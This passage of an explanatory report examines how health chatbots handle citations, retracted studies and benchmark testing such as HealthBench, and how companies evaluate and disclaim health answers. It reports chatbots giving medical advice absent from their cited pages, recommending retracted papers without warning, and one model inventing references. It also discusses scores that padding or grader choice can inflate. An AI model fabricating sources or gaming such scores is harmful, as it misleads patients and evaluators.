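| Statements that passed | About 70% | 89% overall, 94.8% for health | About 57% |

Xu's and Agnoli's teams tested citations differently, so their results don't show that Overviews got much worse between April and September. Xu's team accepted support from any page the Overview cited, while Agnoli's accepted only the pages linked to the statement being checked. If an Overview put the right link under the wrong paragraph, the statement passed in Xu's study and failed in Agnoli's. Agnoli's test is closer to what a reader experiences after clicking a link. Xu's health figure also comes from only 74 Overviews, mostly prompted by short searches on topics in the news.

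Agnoli's figure is uncertain. The program that compared statements with pages passed 47.1% of the statements, but it was stricter than the two researchers who checked 100 by hand. They passed 67 of those, and the program passed 54. Correcting for this gives an estimate of 56.7%, with a plausible range of 45% to 69%. The estimate excludes factual statements with no link, which made up 20.8% of all statements in the Overviews.

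In one of Agnoli's examples, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The Overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, but that instruction wasn't on any of the cited pages. A parent who trusted the links might have kept a tired child up all night.

A statement without support can still be true, and Agnoli and colleagues also tested the Overviews for accuracy and completeness. They had another language model, GPT-4.1, grade them against rubrics that physicians had written for the same questions. Overviews with well-supported statements scored no higher than the rest. Including citations made no measurable difference either. Overviews that cited nothing scored 40.4%, and those with citations scored 39.2%.

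The researchers offer several possible explanations. Gemini may answer mostly from its training, or the software may write the answer first and then look for pages that resemble it. The pages may also be outdated. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, but Google could settle much of the question by publishing how it attaches the links. The team cites earlier research that found people trust an answer more when it has citations.

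About 18% of Overviews answering high-risk questions, where a mistake could do the most harm, cited no sources, compared with 6% for low-risk questions. The gap was smaller among shorter questions (7.5% and 4.3%), so question length accounted for part of it.

### How a correct page can lead to a wrong answer

Even if sources fully supported every sentence, that wouldn't be enough for the woman with an ALT of 31. In 2017 the American College of Gastroenterology set the upper limit of a healthy ALT at 29 to 33 units per litre for men and 19 to 25 for women, and advised doctors to assess people above those limits.

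Suppose a hospital's page follows this guideline and gives the ALT limit as 33 under the heading "Men" and 25 under "Women". The software cuts the page into chunks, and one starts just after the heading "Men". The search fetches that chunk. The model links to the hospital and writes that ALT is normal up to 33, so a result of 31 is nothing to worry about.

The hospital's page is correct and includes the number 33, but the woman's result is 6 units above the limit the page gives for women. She may decide not to mention it to her doctor.

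A source check would pass this answer because it cites a respectable hospital. A claim check might catch the mistake if it used the whole page, but not if it used only the chunk, which no longer contains the word "men". SourceCheckup keeps such conditions when it splits sentences into statements, but it can't restore one that the answer has already lost. In one example, a sentence about an inherited iron disorder gave 28.4% for men and 1.2% for women, and GPT-4 split it into two statements that each named the sex.

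*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions a reader might ask about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it suits the reader's situation. The hospital's page exists and might support the claim. Whether it suits the reader depends on who is asking, so that question requires an answer check.

Nobody seems to have counted how often chatbots drop a condition in this way. Agnoli's results suggest that omissions in general are common. Missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points that the Overviews lost, and wrong statements for the other 11%. Patients could presumably manage without some of the missing details that the physicians wanted, but they need to know when a limit applies only to men.

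The AI company could prevent this mistake by keeping "women" in the rewritten query, or by copying each heading into every chunk beneath it. It could also require answers to include both limits and a reminder that laboratories set their own ranges, which are often higher. The hospital can help by putting both limits in the same sentence, where software is less likely to separate them.

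## What happens downstream when a study is corrected or retracted

A chatbot can quote a page accurately, including every condition it states, and still mislead the reader because a journal has since retracted the study the page relied on. The retraction changes the journal's own record, but anyone who had already copied the article, cited it or pooled its results with those of other studies has to find out separately.

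Journals can also take milder steps than retraction. A correction fixes a mistake and leaves the main findings in place, and an expression of concern warns readers about possible problems. A retraction can follow either fraud or an honest error, and the article normally stays online, labeled as retracted. Publishers remove the text only in rare cases, such as a court order or a danger to public health.

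| Where the study has spread | Who should act | What obliges them | What happens automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal's website | Editor and publisher | Professional code | Nothing |
| Crossref and the Retraction Watch database | Publisher and database staff | Voluntary industry practice | Software can look up an article's status |
| PubMed | US National Library of Medicine | Its own procedure | Searchers see the label once it is there |
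| Papers that cite the study | Their authors | Professional norm | Some reference software warns authors |
| Systematic reviews | Review authors and journals | Professional norm | Nothing |
| Guidelines | Guideline panel | Its own rules on updates | Nothing |
| Training data | AI company | No specific rule | Nothing |
| Search index | Search engine | No specific rule | A new crawl collects the changed page |
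| Chatbot's answer | AI company | No specific rule | A few research tools filter out flagged papers |

### The notice and its labels

Retractions are slow. Xu, Fan and colleagues examined 1,330 retracted randomised trials in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (BMJ, 2025). The median time from publication to retraction was 21.3 months, and a quarter of the trials took about seven and a half years or more. The real delay is probably longer, because these figures leave out flawed trials that nobody has caught yet. The researchers also cite an estimate that journals take a median of 22.1 months to publish a first correction after someone raises a concern.

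The Committee on Publication Ethics updated its retraction guidelines in August 2025, partly because of complaints about delays. Under the new guidelines, journals should publish notices as soon as possible, according to *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* on Retraction Watch, a news site that tracks retractions.

In June 2024, the American standards body NISO advised publishers to put "RETRACTED:" before a retracted paper's title in both the PDF and the web version, according to The Scholarly Kitchen (2024), a blog about academic publishing. NISO also advised them to pass the new status on to databases. But its *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024) is entirely optional and doesn't cover ordinary corrections, so a journal that corrects a dose in a table may do much less to draw attention to the change.

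Retraction labels are often missing even from the publisher's own site. *Characteristics of retracted articles in ophthalmology*, a 2024 study, found that more than 20% of the full texts there had no retraction label. *Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis* cites research showing that only 39% of retracted papers in emergency medicine had a watermark. A PDF downloaded before the retraction won't have a label either.

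Databases have differed widely in how consistently they label retracted articles. *Challenges in Identifying the Retracted Status of an Article*, a 2021 audit, looked for 150 retracted articles in several databases. PubMed, the main free index of medical research, labeled all 150 as retracted. Web of Science labeled 59% of those it listed, Scopus labeled 50%, and CINAHL, a nursing database, labeled none of its 23.

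Crossref, the organisation with which publishers register their articles, now maintains the Retraction Watch database and lets anyone download it free. The database lists about 61,000 retractions from 2010 to 2025, according to Daily Baltic's *Paper mills may influence what AI systems tell users* (2026). Reference managers such as Zotero and EndNote use its data. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) checked a random sample of 397 retracted papers and found that OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, had flagged 392 of them. Software can therefore look up the status of most retracted papers in seconds if it is programmed to do so.

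Many researchers evidently don't check whether the papers they cite have been retracted. In Gracia's sample, 53% of the papers received citations at least a year after their retraction. Most of these papers received few late citations, though, and one accounted for 637 of the 2,210.

### Retracted trials in reviews and guidelines

A retracted trial is harder to remove once someone has pooled it with others. Chang Xu and colleagues looked for systematic reviews that had included any of 1,330 retracted trials in their calculations. They found 847 reviews, which used 312 of the trials, about a quarter of the total.

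A review usually contains several meta-analyses, each pooling the results for one outcome. The team reproduced 3,902 meta-analyses, then repeated each without the retracted trials.

| What changed without the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| Direction of the effect | 8.4% |
| Statistical significance | 16.0% |
| Both direction and significance | 3.9% |
| Size of the effect, by more than half | 15.7% |

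In about four out of five meta-analyses, neither the direction nor the significance of the result changed. Every meta-analysis in the study contained at least one retracted trial, so this proportion doesn't apply to medical reviews in general. Results based on few trials changed most often.

One of the affected reviews, from 2006, compared droperidol with granisetron for nausea after surgery. Across 19 trials, patients who took droperidol were 36% more likely to feel sick than those who took granisetron. Removing the retracted trials left only three, which showed no clear difference. It also removed all eight trials that compared droperidol with a placebo to see whether it causes dizziness.

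The team then searched for guidelines that used the 68 most seriously affected reviews. In these reviews, removing the trials reversed the direction of an effect that was significant before the removal, after it, or both. The team found evidence from these reviews in 157 guideline documents. Of these, 89 were clinical practice guidelines, and most of the others were consensus and position statements.

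The team didn't rework the recommendations, so the count of 157 documents doesn't show how many gave wrong advice. A 2014 guideline on nausea cited the droperidol review but didn't use its comparison with granisetron. A more troubling case is a 2019 guideline on unexplained infertility, which advised against offering aromatase inhibitors such as letrozole on their own because they had no benefit over clomiphene. The review behind this advice had found no clear difference in how many egg-bearing follicles developed. Without one retracted trial, letrozole came out ahead by 0.2 of a follicle, a small difference that doesn't show more couples would have had a baby.

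Of the reviews, 38.3% came out after a journal had retracted at least one of their trials. Looking up each trial before publication could have prevented this. The rest would have needed their calculations redone after the retraction. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* cites research finding that only 5% of systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction. A chatbot that answers from a respected guideline can therefore pass on a retracted result without linking to the retracted paper.

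### Retracted papers in training data

Gracia also searched peS2o, an open collection of scientific papers that developers use to train language models, for papers that journals retracted before December 2022. He found about 12,200. In health and biology, the collection contained 48% of the retracted papers he looked for. In a sample he examined more closely, 79% had no mention of the retraction anywhere in the collection.

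These numbers are approximate. The method for matching papers failed its first accuracy check, so Gracia measured its error rate on new cases and adjusted the total. An AI model did most of the reading. Gracia also co-founded a company that sells related tools. Not all of the papers were wrong, since journals had retracted about a tenth for plagiarism and another tenth for duplicate publication, neither of which makes a result false.

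Corrections seem to reach training data even less often, although the evidence comes from law rather than medicine. Gracia looked for 2,082 official corrections to European Union acts in a legal training dataset and found the original error still in place for 95.5% of them.

Before training a model, a developer can compare its collection with the Retraction Watch database and drop or label the matches. Removing a paper's claims after training is much harder. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) evaluates methods for making a trained model "unlearn" particular claims. In one of its examples, the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 confidently gives an answer that does not reflect later revisions or retractions. Hammer (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, considers checking the finished answer more realistic than changing the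 model.

### Whether chatbots recognise retracted papers

Language models have recognised few retracted papers without a web search. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini to judge the quality of 217 well-known papers from their titles and abstracts, 30 times each. All the papers had been retracted or had raised other concerns. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction, and 73% of the papers got average scores between "internationally excellent" and "world leading". The model's training data ended in October 2023, and the first serious concerns about all but eight of the papers had appeared by then.

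The team also took 61 claims from retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About two-thirds of the answers were that the claim was true, partly true or consistent with research, and 1.1% were that it was false. A claim in a retracted paper can still be true, so some of the positive answers may have been right. The answers were more cautious on prominent health topics. For five claims, three of them about COVID-19, all ten answers expressed doubt.

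Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked models directly about retractions, which the previous experiment had not done. The test covered 161 of the same papers, all retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B identified 18% of them as retracted, Google's Gemma 3 27B identified 16%, and DeepSeek R1 identified 12%. The models often gave the wrong reason for the retractions they identified. They seldom described sound papers as retracted, doing so in about 0.1% of their answers on full texts.

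The same models did far better when the label was in the text. Three articles that Thelwall had included as sound papers turned out to have "RETRACTED:" in their titles, and the models recognised them as retracted in eight of nine attempts. In the earlier study, the team accidentally submitted two retraction notices in place of abstracts, and GPT-4o mini gave both papers close to the lowest possible score. These samples are tiny, but Gracia's larger test with legal texts had a similar result. When he showed five models the original and corrected versions of a passage and asked which applied, they chose the corrected one 53% of the time, barely better than chance. When each version had a date and a label, the four larger models chose correctly at least 99% of the time, although the labels made the task easy.

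As expected, chatbots that can search do somewhat better. Between June and September 2025, Hammer's team tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers, 13 of them medical. It asked each tool for an overview of the topic, relevant articles, and a summary of the paper. It also asked whether the journal had retracted the paper, and why.

| Tool | Papers with all five answers correct, out of 15 | Papers included in overviews without a warning, out of 15 |
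|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot 3.0 | 4 | 2 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The bottom three tools are sold for research. The team suspects that they rely on databases that are not regularly synchronised with sources such as PubMed. The scoring was strict in counting "heavily criticized" as a wrong answer, but lenient in counting a paper's absence from an overview as right even if the tool had not found the paper. The team tested OpenEvidence, the tool for doctors, on only some of the papers. It did well on overviews but poorly at identifying retractions.

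Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, asked three chatbots to identify 93 retracted stem cell papers from their conclusions. ChatGPT-4o warned of the retraction for about half of the papers and Grok 3 for about a third. DeepSeek-v3 identified only one and invented references in 82 of its answers.

Asking a chatbot to check a reference list isn't reliable either. Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 papers, including 50 retracted ones by the German researcher Joachim Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's sound papers, compared with about 4.5% of papers by other people called J. Boldt, which suggests that their answers were partly guesses based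 on his reputation.

Some research tools now check for retractions. In a test by MIT Technology Review, published in September 2025 and reprinted by the AI Incident Database, Consensus cited 18 of 21 retracted papers without a warning. That fell to five after the company added data from Retraction Watch and other sources. Elicit removes papers that OpenAlex flags as retracted, but it still cited five.

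It is less clear how general chatbots handle retractions. In June 2025, Thelwall and colleagues found nothing about retractions in OpenAI's help pages. The newest version of ChatGPT named in any of these tests is ChatGPT 5, which OpenAI has since replaced. In October 2026, McIntosh and Agrawal asked ChatGPT for one authoritative paper on how a particular protein regulates the immune response (*When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, 2026). It recommended a paper that a journal had retracted in July 2024 for falsified data. They don't name the model version, and a single answer can't provide an error rate, but it shows that ChatGPT could still recommend a retracted paper.

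*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score for AI research systems: 1 minus the fraction of a system's supporting citations that are to retracted papers and carry no warning. Because retractions are rare, a system that never checked for them could still often score about 0.998. Readers would therefore learn little from a good average about how a system handles the disputed subjects where retracted papers are concentrated.

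### One retracted trial, month by month

Suppose a journal publishes a trial in which a herbal extract halves the number of migraines, then retracts it 21 months later. The trial is hypothetical, but 21 months was the median time to retraction in the BMJ study.

| Date | Event | What the model can say from training | What a search can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | The journal publishes the trial | – | The article |
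| May 2024 | A crawler copies the article | – | The article |
| February 2025 | A systematic review includes the trial | – | The article and the review |
| June 2025 | The model's training data end | – | The article and the review |
| November 2025 | A company releases the model | The extract works | The article and the review |
| December 2025 | The journal retracts the trial | The extract works | The notice, old copies and the review |
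| December 2026 | People still use the model | The extract works | The notice, old copies and the review |

A woman with migraines asks a chatbot about the extract in December 2026. If the chatbot answers from training alone, it can't mention the retraction, which came six months after its training data ended. A newer model might have learned of the retraction, but Thelwall's 2026 results suggest this is far from certain.

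A search can correct the answer if it fetches the journal's current page and selects a passage that includes the label. The company could make this more dependable by having its software check the retraction data for every article's DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers register with Crossref. The software could then drop a retracted article or add a warning before the model writes anything.

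If the search finds an old PDF on a university's website, it won't help unless the software identifies the article and looks it up. A chunk from the middle of the journal's page may also lack the label, just as the chunk about ALT lost the word "men".

The February 2025 review is harder to deal with because no journal has retracted it, so looking up its DOI shows no problem. The software would have to look up every trial in the review, and even then someone would have to repeat the calculation to find out whether the conclusion still held.

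If the woman had asked in November 2025, no lookup could have found a retraction, though the journal might already have posted an expression of concern.

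## What AI companies test before they release a health chatbot

An AI company can't check every document behind its chatbot's answers, but it can test the answers before it releases a model. OpenAI has published the most about its tests, which probably affect the most people. Among American consumers who use AI for health information, 84% use ChatGPT and 49% use Google's Gemini, according to a January 2026 survey in EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s broader ‘Health in ChatGPT’ rollout tests consumer trust in AI*.

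### How HealthBench works

Developers used to test medical knowledge mostly with exam questions, but in May 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a public test of 5,000 health conversations. In each one, the model has to write the best reply it can to the user's last message, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025).

A group of 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries wrote the rubrics, which contain 48,562 criteria, or almost ten per conversation. The conversations only simulate real use, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Software generated some, and others came from people trying to make models fail. OpenAI also selected the conversations for difficulty, so a score doesn't estimate how often a model goes wrong in ordinary use.

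Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI tests that the UK's AI Security Institute helps run, has a page describing what *HealthBench* contains. About a tenth of the conversations (482) test whether the model recognises an emergency, and 594 test whether it asks for missing information. The largest groups cover uncertain symptoms or evidence, and countries with different medical resources. Of the criteria, 39% concern completeness, 33% accuracy and 16% awareness of the person's situation. The rest concern communication and following instructions.

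### How the points add up

Each criterion carries points, positive for something a good answer should contain and negative for something it shouldn't. The score for one answer is:

score = (positive points earned − points deducted) ÷ positive points available

Suppose the man with liver disease who drinks every day asks how much acetaminophen he can take. A physician might write a rubric like this one, which is invented for illustration:

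| Criterion | Points | Does the answer do this? | Points counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that his liver disease and drinking call for a lower limit | +8 | No | 0 |
| Tells him to ask a doctor or pharmacist first | +5 | Yes | +5 |
| Lists signs of liver damage | +4 | Yes | +4 |
| Mentions that cold remedies can also contain acetaminophen | +3 | Yes | +3 |
| Tells him that 4 grams a day is safe for him | −4 | Yes | −4 |

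The rubric has 20 positive points available. The answer earns 12 and loses 4, so it scores (12 − 4) ÷ 20 = 0.40, which companies usually report as 40. An answer that gave only the warning about his liver would earn 8 points and lose none, so it would also score 0.40, even though its only fault is being short and the first answer could hurt him.

A thorough answer can also score well despite a serious mistake. Inspect Evals illustrates the scoring with a woman who is afraid of starting insulin. The rubric for her case offers 22 positive points and deducts 8 for made-up clinical information. An answer that met every positive criterion but also invented a clinical fact would score 14 ÷ 22, or 0.64, higher than any model's average in OpenAI's latest HealthBench results below.

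### A model as the grader

Testing one model requires 48,562 decisions about its replies, far too many for physicians to make each time, so OpenAI uses one of its own models, GPT-4.1, as the grader. For each decision, GPT-4.1 receives the conversation, the reply and one criterion, and judges whether the reply meets it. OpenAI compared these decisions with physicians' and found about as much agreement as between one physician and another, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. That result is reassuring about the grader, but it also means that on criteria where doctors disagree, the score reflects something like one doctor's opinion.

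A different grader can produce quite different scores. The Inspect Evals maintainers reran two versions of the test with GPT-4o mini, a smaller model. HealthBench Hard consists of 1,000 difficult conversations, while HealthBench Consensus covers 3,671 conversations and grades only 34 behaviours that physicians strongly agreed were important.

| Model | Hard score, OpenAI | Hard score, rerun | Consensus errors, OpenAI | Consensus errors, rerun |
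|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8% | 18% | 8% | 20% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2% | 21% | 12% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 24% | 8% | 19% |

In the rerun, all three models did better on the difficult conversations and made roughly twice as many errors on the agreed behaviours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had been well behind o1 on the Hard version, moved slightly ahead. The rerun used only 250 conversations from each version and a newer release of Gemini, so the grader may not account for all of the difference. Still, comparing two companies' HealthBench scores without knowing which model graded them would be unwise.

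### Scores in 2026

OpenAI reports its test results in system cards, which describe how it tested a new model. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) also covers HealthBench Professional, a test of tasks that clinicians give to chatbots, which OpenAI released in April 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, the test covers consultations, documentation and medical research, and about a third of its examples come from doctors who were looking for the models' weaknesses.

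| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 (58.4) | 57.0 (55.6) | 58.3 (56.9) |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 (33.8) | 33.1 (31.1) | 36.6 (34.2) |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 (95.7) | 95.5 (95.3) | 95.5 (95.4) |
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 (57.2) | 60.5 (64.1) | 64.7 (68.2) |

The scores in parentheses are raw, and the others are adjusted for length. A long answer has more chances to meet positive criteria, so a model could raise its score by padding. OpenAI therefore subtracts points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points for shorter answers. On HealthBench the rate is 2.99 points per 500 characters. GPT-5.5's replies averaged 2,313 characters, which lowered its score by 1.9 points, while Astra's averaged 1,760, which raised its score by 1.4.

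Without the adjustment for length, the older GPT-5.5 would have beaten Astra on HealthBench by 1.5 points. The ranking of the two models therefore depends on the size of the penalty, which OpenAI chose. Some penalty makes sense, since few people want a longer answer for its own sake.

OpenAI believes that HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the best models. Near that ceiling, differences in scores reflect mostly chance and disagreement about the grading rather than the quality of the answers. The company recommends HealthBench Professional for measuring further progress. The gains there are much larger, but that test covers clinicians' tasks, so it provides weaker evidence about the questions patients ask at home. On the Consensus version of HealthBench, the models haven't improved since GPT-5.5, perhaps because there is little room left above 95%.

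On September 22, nineteen days after publishing the card, OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the test. OpenAI deserves credit for announcing the correction, but the change log omits the old scores, so a reader of the current card can't tell how large the mistake was.

### From a test score to a live answer

A model with a good average score can still give some bad answers. TechRound reports that when OpenAI put the same question to a model 16 times, the worst answer could score a third below the average, so a model averaging 60 might occasionally score 40. The person asking usually gets one answer and doesn't know where in the range it falls. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of research on medical language models, reports that models remained unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information. Both findings concern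 models from 2025, and the averages in the Astra card don't show whether newer models are more consistent.

HealthBench includes hundreds of emergency conversations, but ChatGPT Health still performed poorly in an independent test in 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that the product advised less urgent care than the person needed in 52% of emergencies.

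A company may also test something other than what people use, and the score of a model tested alone is a poor guide to the finished product. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on HealthBench Professional by itself and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for medical professionals, which has its own clinical search tool. The Decoder points out that it is unclear how much of the gain comes from that setup and how much from the benchmark's design.

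How long the model works on a question before replying can also matter. OpenAI explains in its *GPT-5.6 August Update* that it runs its safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings because most people use those. The HealthBench section of the Astra card doesn't specify a setting. If OpenAI used a higher one, a quick free answer may be worse than the score suggests.

Rubrics become outdated, as guidelines do. If a physician wrote a criterion in 2025 and the recommended treatment then changed, a model that gave the new advice would lose points until somebody revised the criterion.

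The grader also compares the reply with the criteria, not with the sources behind it. If a reply recommended a herbal extract because of a retracted migraine trial, it would lose points only if a criterion covered that extract. There is no rubric when a real user asks a question, and even in testing, a rubric could catch the mistake about the woman's ALT of 31 only if a physician had thought of the question beforehand and written down the limit for women.

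HealthBench therefore checks a model's answers in a sample of conversations before release. It can show that a model tends to miss emergencies, which the company can then fix for all users.

### OpenAI as its own examiner

OpenAI has reasonable grounds for calling HealthBench a real check. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that the best models' average scores on it doubled within a year. According to Inspect Evals, physicians who wrote replies without AI scored 13. Physicians who could work from the replies of April 2025 models scored 48, compared with 49 for the models alone, so their changes did not improve the replies on this measure. The score of 13 probably reflects length as much as quality, because a doctor who writes three sensible sentences will miss most of the criteria.

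A later comparison partly avoids that problem because people did the judging. For OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, published on June 18, 2026, physicians with unlimited time and internet access but no AI wrote replies to representative health conversations. A separate panel of physicians then compared these with replies from several models in 3,500 reviews. The panel rated replies from GPT-5.5 Instant, which is available to free users, above the physicians' replies on every quality it judged. It also found that the model missed warning signs or failed to ask for information it needed less often than the physicians did.

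According to the same announcement, more than 260 physicians in 60 countries have reviewed over 700,000 example replies, or about 2,700 each. OpenAI had put the total at 600,000 in January and was already using the higher figure in April, when it launched ChatGPT for Clinicians. But ChatGPT handles billions of health messages a week, by OpenAI's count. Even if that means only two billion, the physicians have reviewed one example for about every 2,900 messages in a single week.

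OpenAI also tested ChatGPT for Clinicians in daily medical work before release. Physicians tried 6,924 conversations and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate, according to a company statement quoted by TechTarget. If each conversation counted once, about 28 failed. The testers were OpenAI's own advisers. As doctors, they could recognise and disregard a wrong answer, which patients often can't do, so the same error rate would be more dangerous in a consumer product.

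Critics object that OpenAI evaluates its own products. The Decoder, for example, notes that OpenAI built HealthBench Professional and then used it to show that its product did best. OpenAI replies that the test is public and that its models also rank at the top of outside evaluations such as Stanford's MedHELM. Publishing a test does make cheating harder, because anyone can rerun it. Inspect Evals has rerun HealthBench, and competitors report scores on it.

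Publication doesn't fully answer the objection, because OpenAI uses the physicians' feedback both to shape ChatGPT's responses and to write the criteria for judging them. A model can raise its score by learning to write what these physicians like, including anything they are wrong about. Since the questions are public, other companies' models may also have learned from them in training. OpenAI says it keeps some internal evaluations separate from training, and that progress on them tends to match progress on HealthBench Professional. Those evaluations would be better evidence, but the card gives no scores for them.

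Jialin Liu and Siru Liu (2026), in *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models*, call for independent safety evaluation, risk-based certification, and a system for reporting harm after release. They note that roughly 80 million Americans have limited health literacy and are poorly placed to notice a chatbot's mistakes. The case for independent testing seems strong if people will treat a score as proof of safety. It gives less reason to doubt that the models have improved, since the physicians' panel and the rubric scores both suggest they have.

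### What five companies publish

OpenAI's competitors publish less detail about their health testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models includes results on HealthBench and HealthBench Professional. Anthropic ran most of the card's evaluations itself. Much of what is known about Microsoft's and Amazon's testing comes from Athni's comparison of consumer products.

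| Company | Medical review before release | What happens after release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Physicians write rubrics and review example replies | Software looks for factual errors in live answers, and OpenAI tests new models on conversations that users flagged as wrong |
| Anthropic | HealthBench tests, along with tests on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders | The product refers users to health professionals |
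| Google | Outside medical experts advised on Health Coach | Google's clinicians reviewed AI Overviews after The Guardian criticised them |
| Microsoft | A clinical team vets sources, and Harvard Health supplies expert-written answers | Users can search for a clinician by location, insurance and language |
| Amazon | Athni describes no testing | The assistant can pass users to clinicians at One Medical, Amazon's chain of clinics |

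Microsoft also has outside verification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. The auditor checks the company's procedures, not its medical advice.

Some of the most impressive results come from systems that the public can't use. Microsoft's research system MAI-DxO, which is different from Copilot Health, correctly diagnosed 80% of a set of complex published cases, compared with 20% for panels of experienced physicians. Google Research says it is testing AMIE, a research system that interprets medical histories, laboratory results and images, in clinical research settings. Google DeepMind's AI co-clinician made no critical errors in 97 of 98 test cases, according to MindStudio, a company that sells AI tools. The evaluation usefully counted dangerous omissions as well as false statements, but with only 98 cases, the true rate of critical errors could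 be as high as about 5%. None of this testing covers Google's AI Overviews.

#### Named medical responsibility

OpenAI names many of its medical contributors. Becker's *The health system-affiliated physicians advising OpenAI* lists doctors from institutions such as Mass General Brigham and Stanford who helped to write HealthBench, a test. That doesn't make any of them responsible for what ChatGPT tells a particular patient, whereas a hospital patient can usually find out which doctor is responsible for a decision.

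Amazon and Verily come closer to the hospital arrangement. The One Medical clinicians who take over from Amazon's assistant are licensed and give advice in their own names. At Verily, Google's sister company, licensed providers review users' health records and make personal recommendations. Clinicians are responsible for part of each service, but Athni doesn't describe anyone at either company approving the chatbot's replies before users see them.

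#### Monitoring and reports of errors

OpenAI runs automated monitors on health conversations. In June it announced that the share of responses with at least one flagged factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months. The announcement doesn't give the share itself, which could have fallen from 10% to 2.9% or from 0.1% to 0.029%. The first would be a much larger improvement for users. The monitors also check for factual problems, so they may not catch missing content, which accounted for most of the lost points in the study of Google's AI Overviews described earlier.

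OpenAI also uses conversations that users flagged to test whether a new model repeats the same mistakes, and Astra repeated them much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. This test has a similar gap, because users can flag only the errors they notice, and the most dangerous medical errors are probably the convincing ones.

Menczer's complaint about missing records of harm also applies here, since none of the documents cited describes a public record of wrong health answers.

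### Usage policies and disclaimers

The companies' terms leave the remaining checks to the user. Epstein Becker Green, an American law firm, reviewed the terms for ChatGPT Health and Claude for Healthcare when the products launched in January. Both companies disclaim liability for the accuracy of health answers and state that the products are not intended for diagnosis or treatment. A patient's relationship with a doctor involves professional duties and malpractice law, but the firm describes a consumer's relationship with a chatbot as purely contractual. The firm also notes that no clinician reviews either product's answers in real time. Courts have not yet settled how much such terms protect the companies.

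OpenAI takes the same approach with professionals. Its help page, *ChatGPT for Clinicians*, says they remain responsible for all care decisions and should verify information independently. Doctors are trained to do that and usually have access to guidelines and drug references, but a patient who asks a chatbot because the clinic is closed may have neither the training nor the references.

Usage policies appear to go further than disclaimers because they forbid certain uses. OpenAI's revised policies of October 2025 barred people from using its services to provide tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. People on social media then claimed that ChatGPT would stop answering health questions. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's health research, said this was false and that the model's behaviour had not changed. The rule mainly restricts what people may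 do with the service, so it doesn't involve a professional when someone asks ChatGPT about their own symptoms.

Anthropic's policy in January 2026 required a qualified professional to review Claude's output before anyone relied on it for medical diagnosis or patient care. This rule is sensible for a clinic that builds its own tool on Claude, but someone using Claude for Healthcare at home gets that review only if they ask their own doctor.

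The terms still contain these warnings, but the chatbots' answers now rarely do. In 2025 Sonali Sharma and colleagues tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images. They counted a disclaimer only if the answer included a statement that the model wasn't qualified to give medical advice, so a suggestion to see a doctor was not enough. The share of answers to medical questions with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 models to just under 1% for the 2025 models. For images, it fell from 19.6% in 2023 to about 1% in 2025.

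The companies have some reason to leave disclaimers out. A disclaimer that appears under every answer doesn't help anyone tell which answers are wrong, and people learn to skip it. Advice to call an ambulance for chest pain is more useful than a reminder that the chatbot isn't a doctor, but Sharma's count doesn't include such advice. In the Astra card, OpenAI describes the model's fewer unnecessary caveats as an improvement, though it is referring to answers to harmless requests in general, not only medical ones.

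But the company assumes in its terms that users know they have to check the answer, and many of them would have learned this from the disclaimer. Someone who has never opened the terms of service now gets a fluent answer, perhaps based on their own medical records, with no notice beside it that the company expects them to verify it.

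## What outside researchers test after release, and what users can check

The companies' terms leave the final check of an answer to the user, which assumes that ordinary people can do it. Oxford researchers came close to testing that assumption in an experiment, and other teams have tested the chatbots' answers after release. Most of these studies used models that the companies have since replaced.

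### The Oxford study of people using chatbots

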